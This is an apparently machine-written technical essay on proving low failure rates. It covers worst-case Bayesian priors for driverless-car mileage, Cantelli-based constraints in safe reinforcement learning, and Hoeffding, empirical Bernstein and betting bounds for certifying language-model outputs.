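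The assessor first states the probability θ that the car meets an engineering goal, a rate of fatal events per mile at or below ε. The assessor also states a floor that they believe the rate cannot fall below, because tires burst and engines fail however good the software is. In the main example, ε is 1.09 × 10⁻¹⁰, a hundredth of the human rate, θ is 90% and the floor is 10⁻¹⁵.

Infinitely many prior distributions fit these beliefs. The method uses the one that gives the lowest posterior probability that the rate is at or below the required bound p. Zhao and colleagues prove that this worst-case prior puts all its probability on two points. If no failures occur in the test, those points are ε, the worst rate that still meets the goal, with probability θ, and a rate just above p, with probability 1 − θ. The second point is just above p because, among cars that miss the requirement, those that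 miss it by the least are most likely to complete the test without a failure.

Bayes' theorem then gives the confidence that the rate is at or below p after n clean miles:

θ(1 − ε)^n / [θ(1 − ε)^n + (1 − θ)(1 − p)^n]

To claim with 95% confidence that the car is at least as safe as human drivers (p = 1.09 × 10⁻⁸), the assessor needs odds of 19 to 1. A θ of 90% means starting at 9 to 1, so the clean miles have to multiply the odds by 19/9. This requires

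n ≈ ln(19/9) / (p − ε) ≈ 69 million miles.

The classical calculation, which the RAND Corporation used in a study of driverless cars, requires 275 million miles. If θ is only 10%, the conservative method requires 476 million miles.

Zhao and colleagues warn that a prior chosen to be pessimistic about one quantity, such as confidence in a bound, can be too optimistic about another, such as the expected failure rate.

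### How much of the work the prior does

An obvious objection is that the saving comes from the prior belief rather than the driving. The assessor in the example starts with odds of 9 to 1, and 69 million miles without a death only about doubles them. An assessor who started with θ at 95% would need no miles. A car as deadly as a human driver would have a 47% chance of getting through 69 million miles without a death, so the result is not an upper confidence bound in the sense used so far. The 95% is a degree of belief that can be no better supported than θ.

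Zhao and colleagues reply that the usual alternatives also depend on a prior, and a less defensible one. A uniform or Jeffreys prior adds unjustified assumptions, which strongly affect the answer when there are few or no failures. Their method uses only the beliefs that an assessor can defend and takes the worst case over everything else. It never supports a bound below ε, however many miles the car drives without a failure. They suggest basing θ on the share of similar systems that, having passed similar checks, proved free of safety faults after long use. The best candidates are simple backup systems, such as one that brings the car to a safe stop, because engineers can verify these without analyzing a neural network.

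This answers the charge of hidden assumptions well, but θ is still hard to establish. No driverless car has driven the 27 billion clean miles needed to confirm the example's goal from road data, and Zhao and colleagues do not insist that anyone could justify a goal that strict. The method also saves miles only if the assessor is already fairly confident. At a θ of 50%, it requires 273 million miles, almost the same as RAND's figure.

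The method looks more practical for modest requirements. For a farm vehicle with a goal of one failure in 10,000 miles and a required bound of one in 1,000, a θ of 90% reduces the test from about 3,000 failure-free miles to about 830.

The method requires far more miles after a failure. Once a death has occurred, the favorable 90% sits at the floor instead of at ε under the worst prior, because a death is least likely if the car is nearly perfect. Zhao and colleagues require 3.88 billion miles to support a bound of 4.12 × 10⁻⁹ after one death, compared with 1.15 billion under a uniform prior. Raising the floor from 10⁻¹⁵ to 10⁻¹² would reduce the requirement to 2.2 billion.

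Under the same beliefs, the result for Waymo depends heavily on what counts as a failure. If the San Francisco and Tempe crashes count, showing that the cars are at least as safe as human drivers would take about 3 billion miles, compared with 578 million under the Poisson bound. If they do not count, 69 million miles would be enough, and Waymo passed that long ago. The 3 billion figure is so high partly because a floor of 10⁻¹⁵ makes sense for deaths caused by the car's own defects but not for deaths in which someone else runs into it. An assessor who counts every fatal crash the car is involved in would have to start from different beliefs.

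### Pooling miles across software and cities

These calculations all treat Waymo's miles as draws from one distribution, but the cars and their surroundings have changed. Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report* for the Tempe crash lists version 10 of Waymo's fifth-generation software. By May 2026, a report on another crash, also reproduced by Platform Aeronaut, listed version 11. A new vehicle with sixth-generation hardware began carrying passengers that same month.

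Waymo defends pooling by arguing that splitting the data would weaken the analysis, that recent miles dominate the total, and that safety researchers commonly group different products together. Pooling is reasonable for estimating the service's effect so far, but a bound on pooled miles applies to an average over past versions, and the current version could be worse. Koopman argues that companies should "reset the odometer" after a major update. At 4 million miles a week, a version that had run for a month without a fatal crash would have an upper bound of about 17 per 100 million miles, roughly 14 times the national human rate. Lowering the bound to one per 100 million would take 75 weeks without a major update or a fatal crash.

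Changes of location cause the same difficulty. Waymo's benchmark for human drivers is 1.95 injury crashes per million miles in Phoenix and 6.71 in San Francisco, so a fleet's overall rate can change simply because the share of its driving in each city changes. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) compared Waymo with human drivers in four cities and found that Waymo had 68% fewer crashes of the kind people normally report to the police. Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026) reports that Austin was the exception, with a higher crash rate for Waymo than for human drivers.

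Zhao and colleagues extend their method to a change of version or city by adding φ, the believed probability that the new version is no worse than the old one. If φ is 100%, old miles count in full. If the old version has driven the 69 million clean miles from the earlier example, the new version needs another 19 million clean miles of its own when φ is 99%, and about 170 million when φ is 80%.

That last figure is more than the 69 million that the old version needed from scratch. The calculation for the old version started from a 90% belief that it met the engineering goal, while the calculation for the new one starts only from the belief that it is no worse than the old one. If φ is no higher than 1 − θ, or 10% here, the method gives no confidence in the new version, however many miles either version has driven.

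Developers usually expect an update to make their cars safer, but that expectation is not enough to justify a high φ. In late 2025 Waymo issued a recall to stop its cars from driving past stopped school buses, and said it had fully deployed the corrected software by November 17. A year later, US regulators opened an inquiry into whether the fix had worked, having found that most of the reported incidents happened after November 17, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*.

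## Cost limits in reinforcement learning and the Chebyshev and Cantelli inequalities

A test that only counts failures doesn't measure how close the other trials came to failing. A delivery robot that gets home with 2% of its battery left passes, just like one that gets home with 60%. If the evaluator also records a cost for each trial, such as the energy the robot used, they can use the mean and variance of that cost to bound how often it gets dangerously high.

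*Value-at-Risk Constrained Policy Optimization* (Tangri and Calliess, 2026) applies this idea to reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. Its algorithm (VaR-CPO, or Canary in a later version) is designed to maximize reward while keeping the probability of a costly episode below a chosen limit. It relies on Cantelli's inequality, which bounds the probability of a high cost using only the cost's mean and variance.

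### Deriving the inequalities

Cantelli's inequality follows from a simpler one, Markov's, which applies to any quantity X that cannot be negative. Take a score that is 1 when X is at least a, and 0 otherwise. The ratio X/a is never below this score, so the average of X/a cannot be below the average score, which is the probability that X is at least a:

P(X ≥ a) ≤ mean / a.

If episode costs are never negative and average 10, Markov's inequality implies that at most a tenth of episodes can cost 100 or more. Ramdas and Manole (2023) point out in *Randomized and exchangeable improvements of Markov's, Chebyshev's and Chernoff's inequalities* that the two sides of the inequality are equal only when the variable takes no values other than 0 and the threshold, which here means that every episode costs either 0 or 100.

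Chebyshev's inequality comes from applying Markov's to the squared distance from the mean, (X − μ)², whose average is the variance σ²:

P(|X − μ| ≥ t) ≤ σ² / t².

This covers deviations in both directions, but an evaluator who fears high costs does not mind unusually low ones. To get a bound for high costs alone, add a constant u ≥ 0 before squaring. Any X that is at least t above the mean has (X − μ + u)² ≥ (t + u)², and the average of (X − μ + u)² is σ² + u². By Markov's inequality, the probability is at most (σ² + u²)/(t + u)². This holds for every u, and the lowest value, at u = σ²/t, is Cantelli's inequality:

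P(X − μ ≥ t) ≤ σ² / (σ² + t²).

Cantelli's inequality bounds the probability of a loss at least k standard deviations above the mean by 1/(1 + k²), compared with Chebyshev's 1/k². This is much tighter at one standard deviation (50% instead of 100%), but the difference becomes negligible far from the mean. Both inequalities require a finite variance, which heavy-tailed losses may not have.

For costs that cannot be negative, Markov's inequality sometimes gives a tighter bound than Cantelli's. According to *Chebyshev Inequalities for Products of Random Variables* (2016), Markov's bound is the best possible for thresholds between μ and μ + σ²/μ. For example, if the mean is 10 and the standard deviation is 30, the probability of a cost of 50 or more is at most 20% by Markov's inequality and 36% by Cantelli's.

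### Training a robot to save its battery

Tangri and Calliess want the probability that an episode's total cost reaches a limit ℓ to be at most ε. They require Cantelli's bound to be at most ε, which rearranges to

(1/ε − 1) × σ² ≤ (ℓ − μ)².

When ε is 2%, the mean has to be at least seven standard deviations below the limit. If costs followed a bell curve, about two would be enough.

In each round of training, the algorithm runs a batch of episodes with its current policy (the rule that picks its actions) and estimates the mean cost and the mean squared cost. It then looks for a policy that earns more reward and meets the constraint. It searches only among policies close to the current one, because the estimates provide little information about very different behavior.

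The squared cost of an episode is not the sum of the squared costs of its steps, which makes it hard to tell which actions raised the variance. The algorithm therefore tracks y, the cost so far in the episode. A step with cost c raises the squared total by c² + 2yc, so the algorithm can attribute that amount to the step. It must also check the mean separately, because a mean far above the limit would satisfy the squared formula too. If the mean is above the limit, the algorithm lowers it first.

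Tangri and Calliess compared VaR-CPO with three other algorithms. PPO ignores costs. CPO limits the average cost, which is the failure probability if a failure has a cost of 1 and everything else has a cost of 0. CPPO limits the average cost of the worst few percent of episodes.

In one task, IcyLake, the program crosses a small grid. A snow tile always costs 2. An ice tile costs 0.5, plus another 10 if the program slips, which happens 10% of the time. Ice has a lower average cost, 1.5, but is riskier. The safety rule allows at most 5% of crossings to cost more than 15. PPO and CPO learned to cross on ice, and only VaR-CPO switched entirely to snow.

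A path of six tiles shows how the inequality leads to this choice. Six snow tiles always cost 12. Six ice tiles cost 9 on average, but the program slips at least twice in 11% of crossings, which takes the cost above the limit of 15. Cantelli's inequality bounds the probability of exceeding the limit on ice at 60%, which is loose, but the algorithm still correctly rejects the ice path. If the limit were 25, only 1.6% of ice crossings would exceed it, but the bound would be 17%, and the algorithm would reject a path that meets the rule.

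In the other task, EcoAnt, a simulated robot runs as fast as it can on a limited battery. The rule allowed it to run out of power in at most 10% of episodes. With a battery of 500 units, the robot never ran out during training with VaR-CPO, but sometimes did with CPO and CPPO. With 50 units, all the algorithms started out unsafe, and only VaR-CPO controlled its energy use while still performing competitively.

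The later version lowered the allowed violation rate to 2%, added a third task and a fourth competitor, and trained each algorithm 30 times. CPPO had violations in 32% to 37% of IcyLake episodes under all 12 settings that Tangri and Calliess tried. In EcoAnt, even its best settings produced about twice as many violations as allowed. The comparison, if anything, favored CPPO, because it was the only algorithm they tuned by search.

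VaR-CPO can learn from safe episodes because they also have costs. If 1% of 1,000 episodes exceed the cost limit, an algorithm that counts violations learns from about ten episodes, while one that uses the mean and variance learns from every episode with a cost above zero. Tangri and Calliess acknowledge that this advantage disappears when costs are rare. A robot's battery level shows how close it is to running out, but there may be no similar measure of how close a chatbot came to failing when it refused a thousand requests for a poison recipe.

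Tangri and Calliess also prove an upper bound on how much a single update can violate the constraint. The bound is proportional to γ/(1 − γ)², where γ is the discount factor for later costs. The later version's experiments use γ = 1, which makes the bound infinite, so the theorem does not limit violations in that setting and the evidence for the algorithm is experimental.

### The price of using only the mean and variance

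Cantelli's bound is the best possible for someone who knows only the mean and variance. Suppose X is μ + t with probability σ²/(σ² + t²), and μ − σ²/t the rest of the time. Its mean is μ, its variance is σ², and the probability that it is at least t above the mean is exactly Cantelli's bound. *Chebyshev’s inequality and ‘UCL’* (2018) suggests that an easy way to find such worst cases is to fix the probability of a large deviation and look for the smallest possible variance.

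This worst case is realistic for AI. A system that does $1 million of damage one time in 10,000, and no harm otherwise, has a mean cost of $100 and a standard deviation of about $10,000. The disaster is about 100 standard deviations above the mean, and Cantelli's bound at that distance is 1 in 10,000, which is exactly the true rate.

An evaluator who cannot rule out such a system needs a very large margin. The table shows how many standard deviations above the mean the danger threshold must be for each assumption to guarantee the stated probability.

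| Probability of reaching the threshold | Mean and variance only | One peak | One peak and symmetric | Bell curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4.4 | 2.8 | 2.1 | 1.6 |
| 2% | 7.0 | 4.6 | 3.3 | 2.1 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 100 | 67 | 47 | 3.7 |
| 1 in a million | 1,000 | 667 | 471 | 4.8 |

Bank regulators have accepted a margin of this kind for losses with a 1% probability. Under the rules that Barrieu and Scandolo (2013) describe in *Assessing Financial Model Risk*, a bank's capital charge was normally at least three times its own recent estimates of such a loss. One justification is that, for probabilities between 1% and 5%, the worst loss compatible with the mean and variance is roughly three to four times the figure a normal distribution gives. At a probability of one in a million, the multiplier would be about 210.

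### Assuming a single peak

The worst-case distribution has two separate peaks. If the evaluator can assume that the distribution has only one, with probabilities falling away on both sides, the Vysochanskij-Petunin inequality gives a lower bound. Its one-sided version is

P(X − μ ≥ kσ) ≤ (4/9) / (1 + k²), for k of at least √(5/3), or about 1.3.

*Extremal cases of distortion risk measures with partial information* (2024) gives the worst case that remains. Nearly all the probability sits at a point just below the mean, and the rest is spread evenly out to about 1.5 times the distance to the threshold. Only a third of this spread-out probability lies beyond the threshold, because a distribution with a single peak can't concentrate its extreme values there.

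The improvement is useful for moderate probabilities. Pukelsheim (1994), in *The Three Sigma Rule*, uses the two-sided version to derive the familiar rule that at most 5% of values are more than three standard deviations from the mean, compared with 11% from Chebyshev's inequality alone. The improvement hardly matters for rare events, since a threshold 667 standard deviations above the mean is about as impractical as one at 1,000.

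Wang, Jasour and Williams (2020), in *Non-Gaussian Chance-Constrained Trajectory Planning for Autonomous Vehicles under Agent Uncertainty*, use these inequalities to plan a car's path around other road users while keeping the probability of a collision below a set limit at each moment. They propose using the tightest inequality whose assumptions hold: Cantelli's in general, Vysochanskij-Petunin if the distribution has one peak, and Gauss's, which gives 2/(9k²), if it is also symmetric. The planner was fast enough to plan five seconds ahead while driving.

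Another driver may turn or go straight, which gives the distribution of predicted positions two peaks. Wang, Jasour and Williams bound the collision probability for each maneuver separately, then average the bounds, weighted by the probability of each maneuver. They prove that this average is at least as tight as the bound from applying the inequality to the combined distribution.

The planner takes its means and variances from a prediction system, so its guarantee depends on the accuracy of those predictions. An evaluator of an AI system usually has no such predictor and would have to infer from test results that the distribution has a single peak. But rare disasters can form a second peak, and a sample without disasters would not show it.

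### Bounding a failure rate after a clean result

The same inequalities can bound a failure rate estimated by counting failures. If the true rate is p, the share of failures in n independent trials has mean p and variance p(1 − p)/n. If no trial fails, this share is 0, which is p below its mean.

By Chebyshev's inequality, the probability of that is at most (1 − p)/(np). The evaluator can reject every p for which this is below 5%, which leaves an upper bound of

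20 / (n + 20).

Cantelli's inequality, applied to low values instead of high ones, puts the probability of a clean result at no more than (1 − p)/(1 − p + np). Setting this to 5% gives

19 / (n + 19).

If a model has no failures on 520 prompts, the number in AdvBench, Chebyshev's inequality bounds its failure rate at 3.7% and Cantelli's at 3.5%. The exact bound is 0.57%. All three are valid, but Cantelli's is about six times the exact bound.

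The exact bound is tighter because it uses the full independence of the trials, while the variance formula behind Cantelli's bound requires only that no two trials be correlated. The variance formula also adapts easily to clusters of similar prompts, since the evaluator can replace n with the effective sample size. For AdvBench with a correlation of 0.5, Cantelli's bound would be 15%. Counting each distinct behavior as one trial gives a better bound of 5.0% and doesn't require knowing the correlation, so Cantelli's inequality is of little use here.

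Ramdas and Manole tightened Chebyshev's inequality with a random number. The evaluator draws U uniformly between 0 and 1 and multiplies the margin of error by √U, which shrinks it by a third on average without reducing the confidence. However, two evaluators with the same data would report different bounds, and an evaluator who kept drawing until U was small would have no valid bound.

### Why sample estimates are dangerous

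The bounds 20/(n + 20) and 19/(n + 19) need no estimate of the variance, because p determines it. With graded costs, the mean and variance are separate unknowns, and the inequalities require their true values. Substituting sample estimates gives a plug-in bound, which can be badly misleading.

Suppose ordinary episodes have a mean cost of 1 and a standard deviation of 1, and never cost as much as 500. One episode in 10,000 is a disaster that costs 1,000. With the true mean and variance, Cantelli's bound on the probability of a cost of 500 or more is about 4 in 10,000, four times the real rate. But a test of 1,000 episodes has a 90% chance of containing no disaster. If it contains none, the sample mean and standard deviation would both be close to 1, and the bound computed from them would be about 4 in a million, one twenty-fifth of the real rate.

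The result is even worse when the evaluator counts failures. If the test finds none, the sample mean and variance are both zero, so the plug-in bound is zero no matter how few trials the evaluator ran.

VaR-CPO also uses estimates during training. Tangri and Calliess show that using the sample mean in the constraint makes a policy look slightly safer than it is, by σ²/(εN) on average for N episodes. They prove that this error is small compared with the constraint itself, but the proof assumes that the average fourth power of the cost is at most a fixed multiple of the square of the average squared cost. In the disaster example, that multiple would have to be almost 10,000, so the proof would guarantee little for a batch of a few hundred episodes.

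John Saw, Mark Yang and Tse Chin Mo published a repair in 1984. Let m and s be the mean and standard deviation of a sample of n values, and let x be the next value. For s above zero, their approach gives

P(|x − m| ≥ ks) ≤ ⌊(n + 1)(n² − 1 + nk²) / (n²k²)⌋ / (n + 1),

where the half-brackets mean rounding down. Stellato, Van Parys and Goulart (2015), in *Multivariate Chebyshev Inequality with Estimated Mean and Variance*, extend the result to several quantities at once and show that it approaches the ordinary Chebyshev bound as the sample grows.

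The proof treats the sample and the next value as one set of n + 1 values. Only a limited number can be far from the rest, because each distant value also increases the spread of the whole set. If the values are exchangeable, the new one is equally likely to be any of the n + 1, so the chance that it is one of the distant values is at most that limit divided by n + 1. The proof does not require the true variance to be known, or even finite.

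For large k, only one value can be that extreme, so the bound cannot fall below 1/(n + 1). In the disaster example, the repaired bound is 1 in 1,001, which is ten times the real rate, whereas the original bound was a twenty-fifth of it. A bound of one in a million would require at least 999,999 episodes, however low and steady their costs were. The repair therefore removes most of the hope of using the mean and variance to learn about rare events from a small test.

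This floor is also not an upper confidence bound on the failure rate. By the same counting argument, the probability of n clean trials followed by a failure is at most 1/(n + 1), or 0.19% for 520 prompts. This guarantee is marginal, meaning that it averages over all the tests the evaluator might have run and does not bound the chance of failure after the particular test that was run. A model with a failure rate of 0.5% would pass all 520 prompts about 7% of the time, and its next answer would still have a 0.5% chance of failing.

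## Structured language-model output and the Hoeffding, Bernstein and betting bounds

An unknown variance is much less of a problem when the evaluator knows the largest possible loss. If every loss lies between 0 and 1, the evaluator can use a sample to compute an upper confidence bound on the true average loss, whatever the distribution. Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, compared three such bounds by applying them to language models that produce structured output, such as a list of the people and places in a news story.

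Each answer in the study has a score for how reliable it seems, such as the share of ten sampled answers that agree with the model's main answer. The system gives the answer if the score reaches a threshold and abstains otherwise. The evaluator looks for a threshold for which, with 90% confidence, the average loss among the answers given is at most a target α. Kotte calls this procedure conformal risk control.

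For trivia questions and multiple-choice tests, the loss is 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one. For lists of names and JSON output, the loss depends on how many items the model missed or got wrong, so a partly correct answer has a loss between 0 and 1. The exact binomial bound does not apply to these graded losses.

Kotte tested 716 configurations, each a combination of a model, a dataset, a score and a target. The tests covered six open models with 3 to 72 billion parameters, eight datasets, six scores, and targets of 5%, 10%, 15% and 20%. In each configuration, Kotte used 60% of the examples to set the threshold and the other 40% to test it.

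### Hoeffding's inequality

Let X̄ be the average of n independent losses between 0 and 1, and let μ be their true mean. Hoeffding's inequality limits the probability that the sample average is too low by t or more:

P(μ − X̄ ≥ t) ≤ exp(−2nt²).

The proof uses Markov's inequality, as Chebyshev's does, but applies it to an exponential instead of a square. For any λ > 0, the sample average is at least t below μ exactly when exp(λ × Σ(μ − Xᵢ)) is at least exp(λnt). Because the losses are independent, the mean of this exponential is the product of n means, one for each loss. Hoeffding showed that each of these means is at most exp(λ²/8), whatever the distribution. By Markov's inequality, the probability that the sample average is at least t below μ is therefore at most exp(nλ²/8 − λnt). Setting λ = 4t minimizes this bound and gives exp(−2nt²).

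Let δ be the chance of error that the evaluator accepts, such as 0.05 for a 95% bound. Setting exp(−2nt²) equal to δ and solving for t gives the upper confidence bound:

X̄ + √(ln(1/δ) / (2n)).

The 8 in the proof comes from the largest variance that a loss between 0 and 1 can have, which is 1/4, reached when the loss is 0 half the time and 1 the other half. A loss that is 1 in one trial per thousand and 0 otherwise has a variance of about 0.001, 250 times smaller, but Hoeffding's bound has the same margin for both. The margin always shrinks as 1/√n, so halving it takes four times as many trials.

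This makes the bound very loose for rare events. After 520 clean prompts, it is 5.4% at 95% confidence, compared with 0.57% for the exact bound and 3.5% for Cantelli's. A bound of one in a million would take 1.5 trillion clean trials, compared with 3 million for the exact bound.

Waudby-Smith and Ramdas (2020) point out in *Estimating means of bounded random variables by betting* that Hoeffding's original paper also contains a tighter version of his inequality, which compares each loss with a yes-or-no variable that has the same mean. When all n losses are zero, this version gives (1 − p)^n, the formula behind the exact bound, so the looseness of the familiar inequality comes from simplifying this one.

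*Risk-Certified Prompt Optimization for LLM-as-a-Judge Guardrails* (Jawad, Landeau and colleagues, 2026) proves that the exact bound is never above Hoeffding's when losses are only 0 or 1. But Wang and colleagues, who also set a threshold for when a model should answer, reported that Hoeffding's bound kept more correct answers on one benchmark. With one model and a 25% error target, it kept 92% of them, compared with 79% for the exact bound. This is probably because they scored a trial as zero if its test error exceeded the target. The exact bound lets the system answer more questions, so the error rate is closer to the target and exceeds it by chance more often.

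### Using the sample variance

Bennett's inequality has a smaller margin when the variance V is small:

√(2V ln(1/δ) / n) + ln(1/δ) / (3n).

But the evaluator doesn't know V, and using the sample variance in its place would give a plug-in bound. Maurer and Pontil (2009), in *Empirical Bernstein Bounds and Sample Variance Penalization*, solved this by also bounding how far the true standard deviation is likely to exceed the sample one. They split the accepted error between the two statements, which turns 1/δ into 2/δ, and the result is the empirical Bernstein bound:

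X̄ + √(2V̂ ln(2/δ) / n) + 7 ln(2/δ) / (3(n − 1)),

where V̂ is the sample variance. After a clean result V̂ is zero, and only the last term remains. The empirical Bernstein bound is 1.7% after 520 clean prompts, about three times the exact bound, and it shrinks as 1/n.

The last term of the empirical Bernstein bound is large in small samples. Kotte calculates that, at 90% confidence, the bound is always looser than Hoeffding's for samples of 34 or fewer. With 120 answers, it is tighter only if the sample variance is below 0.056, which for right-or-wrong answers means an error rate below about 6%. With 600 answers, the variance must be below 0.147, or an error rate below about 18%.

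Kotte uses ln(2/δ) in Hoeffding's bound as well, although ln(1/δ) would be enough. This widens the margin by 14% at 90% confidence, which puts Hoeffding's bound at a small disadvantage in the comparison.

### Betting that the error rate is low

The third bound treats the test as a series of bets. A gambler starts with $1 and bets that the average loss is below the target α. Before each answer, the gambler chooses a stake κ. If the answer turns out to have loss r, the gambler's wealth is multiplied by

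1 + κ(α − r).

If the true average loss is exactly α, this multiplier averages 1, so the game is fair. If the true average loss is higher, the gambler loses money on average. Steady gains are therefore evidence that the true average loss is below α.

By Ville's inequality, a gambler who starts with $1, never goes into debt and has no favorable bets has a probability of at most δ of ever reaching $1/δ. For example, a gambler who stops on reaching $10 has an expected final wealth of at most $1, so by Markov's inequality the probability of finishing with $10 or more is at most 10%. An evaluator who certifies a system only when the gambler's wealth reaches $10 therefore has at most a 10% chance of certifying a system whose average loss is above the target.

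Kotte's gambler stakes nothing on the first answer. After that, the stake is (α − m) / (α(1 − α)), where m is the average loss so far, with a minimum of 0 and a maximum of 0.5. With a target of 20% and one wrong answer in seven, the game goes like this:

| Answer | Average loss before it | Stake | Loss | Wealth after it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none yet | 0 | 0 | $1.00 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | $1.10 |
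| 3 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | $1.21 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | $0.73 |
| 5 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | $0.73 |
| 6 | 0.20 | 0 | 0 | $0.73 |
| 7 | 0.17 | 0.21 | 0 | $0.76 |

At the maximum stake, one wrong answer costs more than five right answers earn. If every answer were right, the wealth would first exceed $10 at the 26th answer.

The stake may depend on earlier answers but not on the one the gambler is betting on. Under Ville's inequality, the evaluator could stop as soon as the wealth reached $10, but Kotte uses only the final wealth. The final wealth depends on the order of the answers, so Kotte plays the game in 22 orders fixed in advance and takes the lowest final wealth, which can only make a certificate harder to get.

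Waudby-Smith and Ramdas get a full confidence bound by playing a separate betting game against each possible value of the average. The upper bound is the highest value against which the gambler's wealth has not yet reached $1/δ$. They also show that Hoeffding's proof amounts to a betting game with odds that are unfavorable to the gambler, which is one reason his bound is loose. Their own game is fair, and it doesn't require independent losses as long as each loss has the same expected value given the earlier ones.

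The table shows how many answers, all with zero loss, each method needs to certify a target at 90% confidence under Kotte's formulas. It also includes the exact bound for comparison.

| Method | Target of 5% | Target of 1% | Target of 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding | 600 | 14,979 | 150 million |
| Empirical Bernstein | 141 | 701 | 69,902 |
| Betting, with stakes up to 0.5 | 95 | 463 | 46,054 |
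| Exact binomial | 45 | 230 | 23,025 |

The betting method needs about twice as many answers as the exact bound because it limits the stakes. A gambler who always staked the most possible, 1/(1 − α), would reach $10 after the same number of clean answers as the exact bound requires, but a single wrong answer would leave them with nothing.

### Results at strict and relaxed targets

Hoeffding's bound certified 51 of the 716 configurations, empirical Bernstein 72 and betting 80. Empirical Bernstein certified every configuration that Hoeffding did, and betting certified all 72 of empirical Bernstein's. None of the certified configurations exceeded its target on the test data. When Kotte repeated the experiment with five random splits of the data, one of the 409 betting certificates failed, far below the 10% allowed.

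Most of the certificates came from one easy task, extracting JSON fields from documents:

| Method | Certified, JSON (of 88) | Certified, all other tasks (of 628) |
|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding | 47 | 4 |
| Empirical Bernstein | 65 | 7 |
| Betting | 72 | 8 |

The average loss on the JSON task was 3.3%, compared with 33% to 80% on the other datasets. Kotte acknowledges that the JSON examples follow templates, which may explain the high success rate. The study is therefore mainly evidence about how the three bounds compare when errors are already uncommon.

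Hoeffding's bound could not certify the 5% target on this task because it requires 600 perfect answers, and only 360 of the dataset's 600 examples were available for setting the threshold. Empirical Bernstein certified 9 of the 22 JSON configurations at this target, and betting certified 12.

The order changed when Kotte relaxed the target. At 30%, Hoeffding certified 42 of 179 configurations, betting 41 and empirical Bernstein 35. At 40%, the counts were 57, 55 and 48. Higher targets admit answers with higher error rates and therefore more variance. This removes most of empirical Bernstein's advantage, but its extra term remains. In one configuration, a small model got 21.6% of 222 trivia questions wrong. Hoeffding's bound was 29.8%, just below the 30% target, and empirical Bernstein's was 31.6%. Because these answers are either right or wrong, the exact bound is also available, and it would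 have been about 26%.

Kotte also tried a test that combines the tighter version of Hoeffding's inequality with a bound based on the binomial distribution. It certified 94 configurations at the strict targets, more than any of the three in the main comparison. But 6 of its 479 certificates across the five splits (1.3%) failed on test data, so Kotte left it out to keep the main comparison free of violations. An evaluator who accepts a 10% chance of error has little reason to avoid it.

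The strictest target, 5%, allows 50,000 errors per million answers, far above any threshold for catastrophic failures. The study shows that the choice of bound matters when a claim about common errors is based on a few hundred examples. For a target of one in 10,000, even the exact bound would require more examples than all eight datasets contain.

### The least a system must abstain

If a model's average loss μ is above the target, no choice of bound can avoid some abstention. Suppose the system answers a share q of its inputs. The answers it gives may have an average loss of at most α, and the answers it withholds can have an average loss of at most 1, so

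μ ≤ αq + (1 − q).

Rearranging this shows that the share it withholds, 1 − q, must be at least

(μ − α) / (1 − α).

The 72-billion-parameter model had an average loss of 24% on a set of news stories. To reduce the average loss to 10% on the answers it gives, it would have to withhold at least 15.6% of its answers. That would be enough only if every withheld answer were completely wrong, which requires a score that identifies the worst answers perfectly. If the score carried no information about errors, the system would have to withhold everything.

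Kotte uses this minimum to explain why so few configurations outside the JSON task were certified. That is only part of the explanation, because a system that abstains often enough can still meet the target. Another part is that the scores were poor. On the three name-extraction datasets, scores based on the model's word probabilities ranked a good answer above a bad one only 51% to 54% of the time, barely better than chance. Scores based on agreement among ten sampled answers did so 65% to 72% of the time.

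When failures are rare, the minimum share of answers a system must withhold is tiny. A system that fails once in 100,000 uses could reach one failure in a million by withholding nine answers per million, if a filter could identify nine that would fail. Finding those answers is hard, and so is collecting enough data to show that the filter works.

### A threshold set on other data

Kotte also applied thresholds set on one dataset to another, moving them from news stories to social media posts or Wikipedia text, and from trivia questions to questions people had typed into Google. With a target of 10%, the average loss was above the target in 14 of 16 such transfers. In one of them, 56% of the answers given were wrong. In the two that met the target, the system gave almost no answers.

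A method that adjusts the threshold after each answer also failed in 14 of the 16 transfers, at all seven adjustment speeds Kotte tried. This is little evidence about adaptive methods in general, because the rule printed in the paper lowers the threshold after a wrong answer, which makes the system more likely to answer just after a mistake.

Kotte then tested a monitor that keeps a running bound for each threshold and lets the system answer only while at least one of those bounds is below the target. It had no violations in the 16 transfers because it certified none of them and withheld every answer. The theoretical minimum to withhold was between 33% and 83%, so a perfect filter could have answered some of the questions. On easier data, from a 14-billion-parameter model on the JSON task, the monitor allowed 65% of the answers, and none of those contained an error.

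The monitor needs the true loss of every answer, including those it withholds. Kotte argues that no method can guarantee the target under arbitrary shift if it has only the losses of the answers it gives, because an adversary could make the first of those answers wrong. But an adversary could do the same to a monitor that has every loss, by waiting until the monitor starts to answer. The monitor's guarantee covers the average over all past answers that reached the threshold, including withheld ones, so after a sudden change it could still let through a run of bad answers before its bound reflected the change.

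### Choosing on the certifying data

All these bounds assume that the evaluator fixed the threshold before looking at the losses. Trying many options and keeping one that passes can make the bound misleading. For example, suppose 20 versions of a system all have error rates slightly above the target, and each has a 10% chance of passing the test anyway. If the results were independent, there would be an 88% chance that at least one version passes.

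The simplest correction is to divide the accepted error δ by the number of options, N. Maurer and Pontil show that this replaces ln(1/δ) with ln(N/δ) in Hoeffding's bound. At 90% confidence, the margin is 52% wider with 20 options than with one, and 82% wider with 200.

Kotte chooses among 200 thresholds without this correction by testing them in a fixed order, starting with the strictest. Each test uses the full 90% confidence, and the procedure stops at the first failure. To certify any threshold whose true average loss is above the target, the procedure must certify the first such threshold in the order, and the chance of that is at most 10%. This holds even if the error rate rises and falls along the order, but the order must not depend on the losses. An earlier version of Kotte's software searched all the thresholds without this rule, and Kotte reran the results after correcting it.

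Kotte's fixed-order testing starts at the strictest threshold that leaves at least 20 answers, but 20 are too few to pass even if all of them are perfect. At a 20% target, the betting method needs 26 perfect answers, empirical Bernstein 36 and Hoeffding 38. A configuration could therefore be certified only if enough answers shared the top scores, which probably reduced the number of configurations certified by all three methods. Starting with a larger group would have kept the guarantee, provided the evaluator chose its size without looking at the losses.

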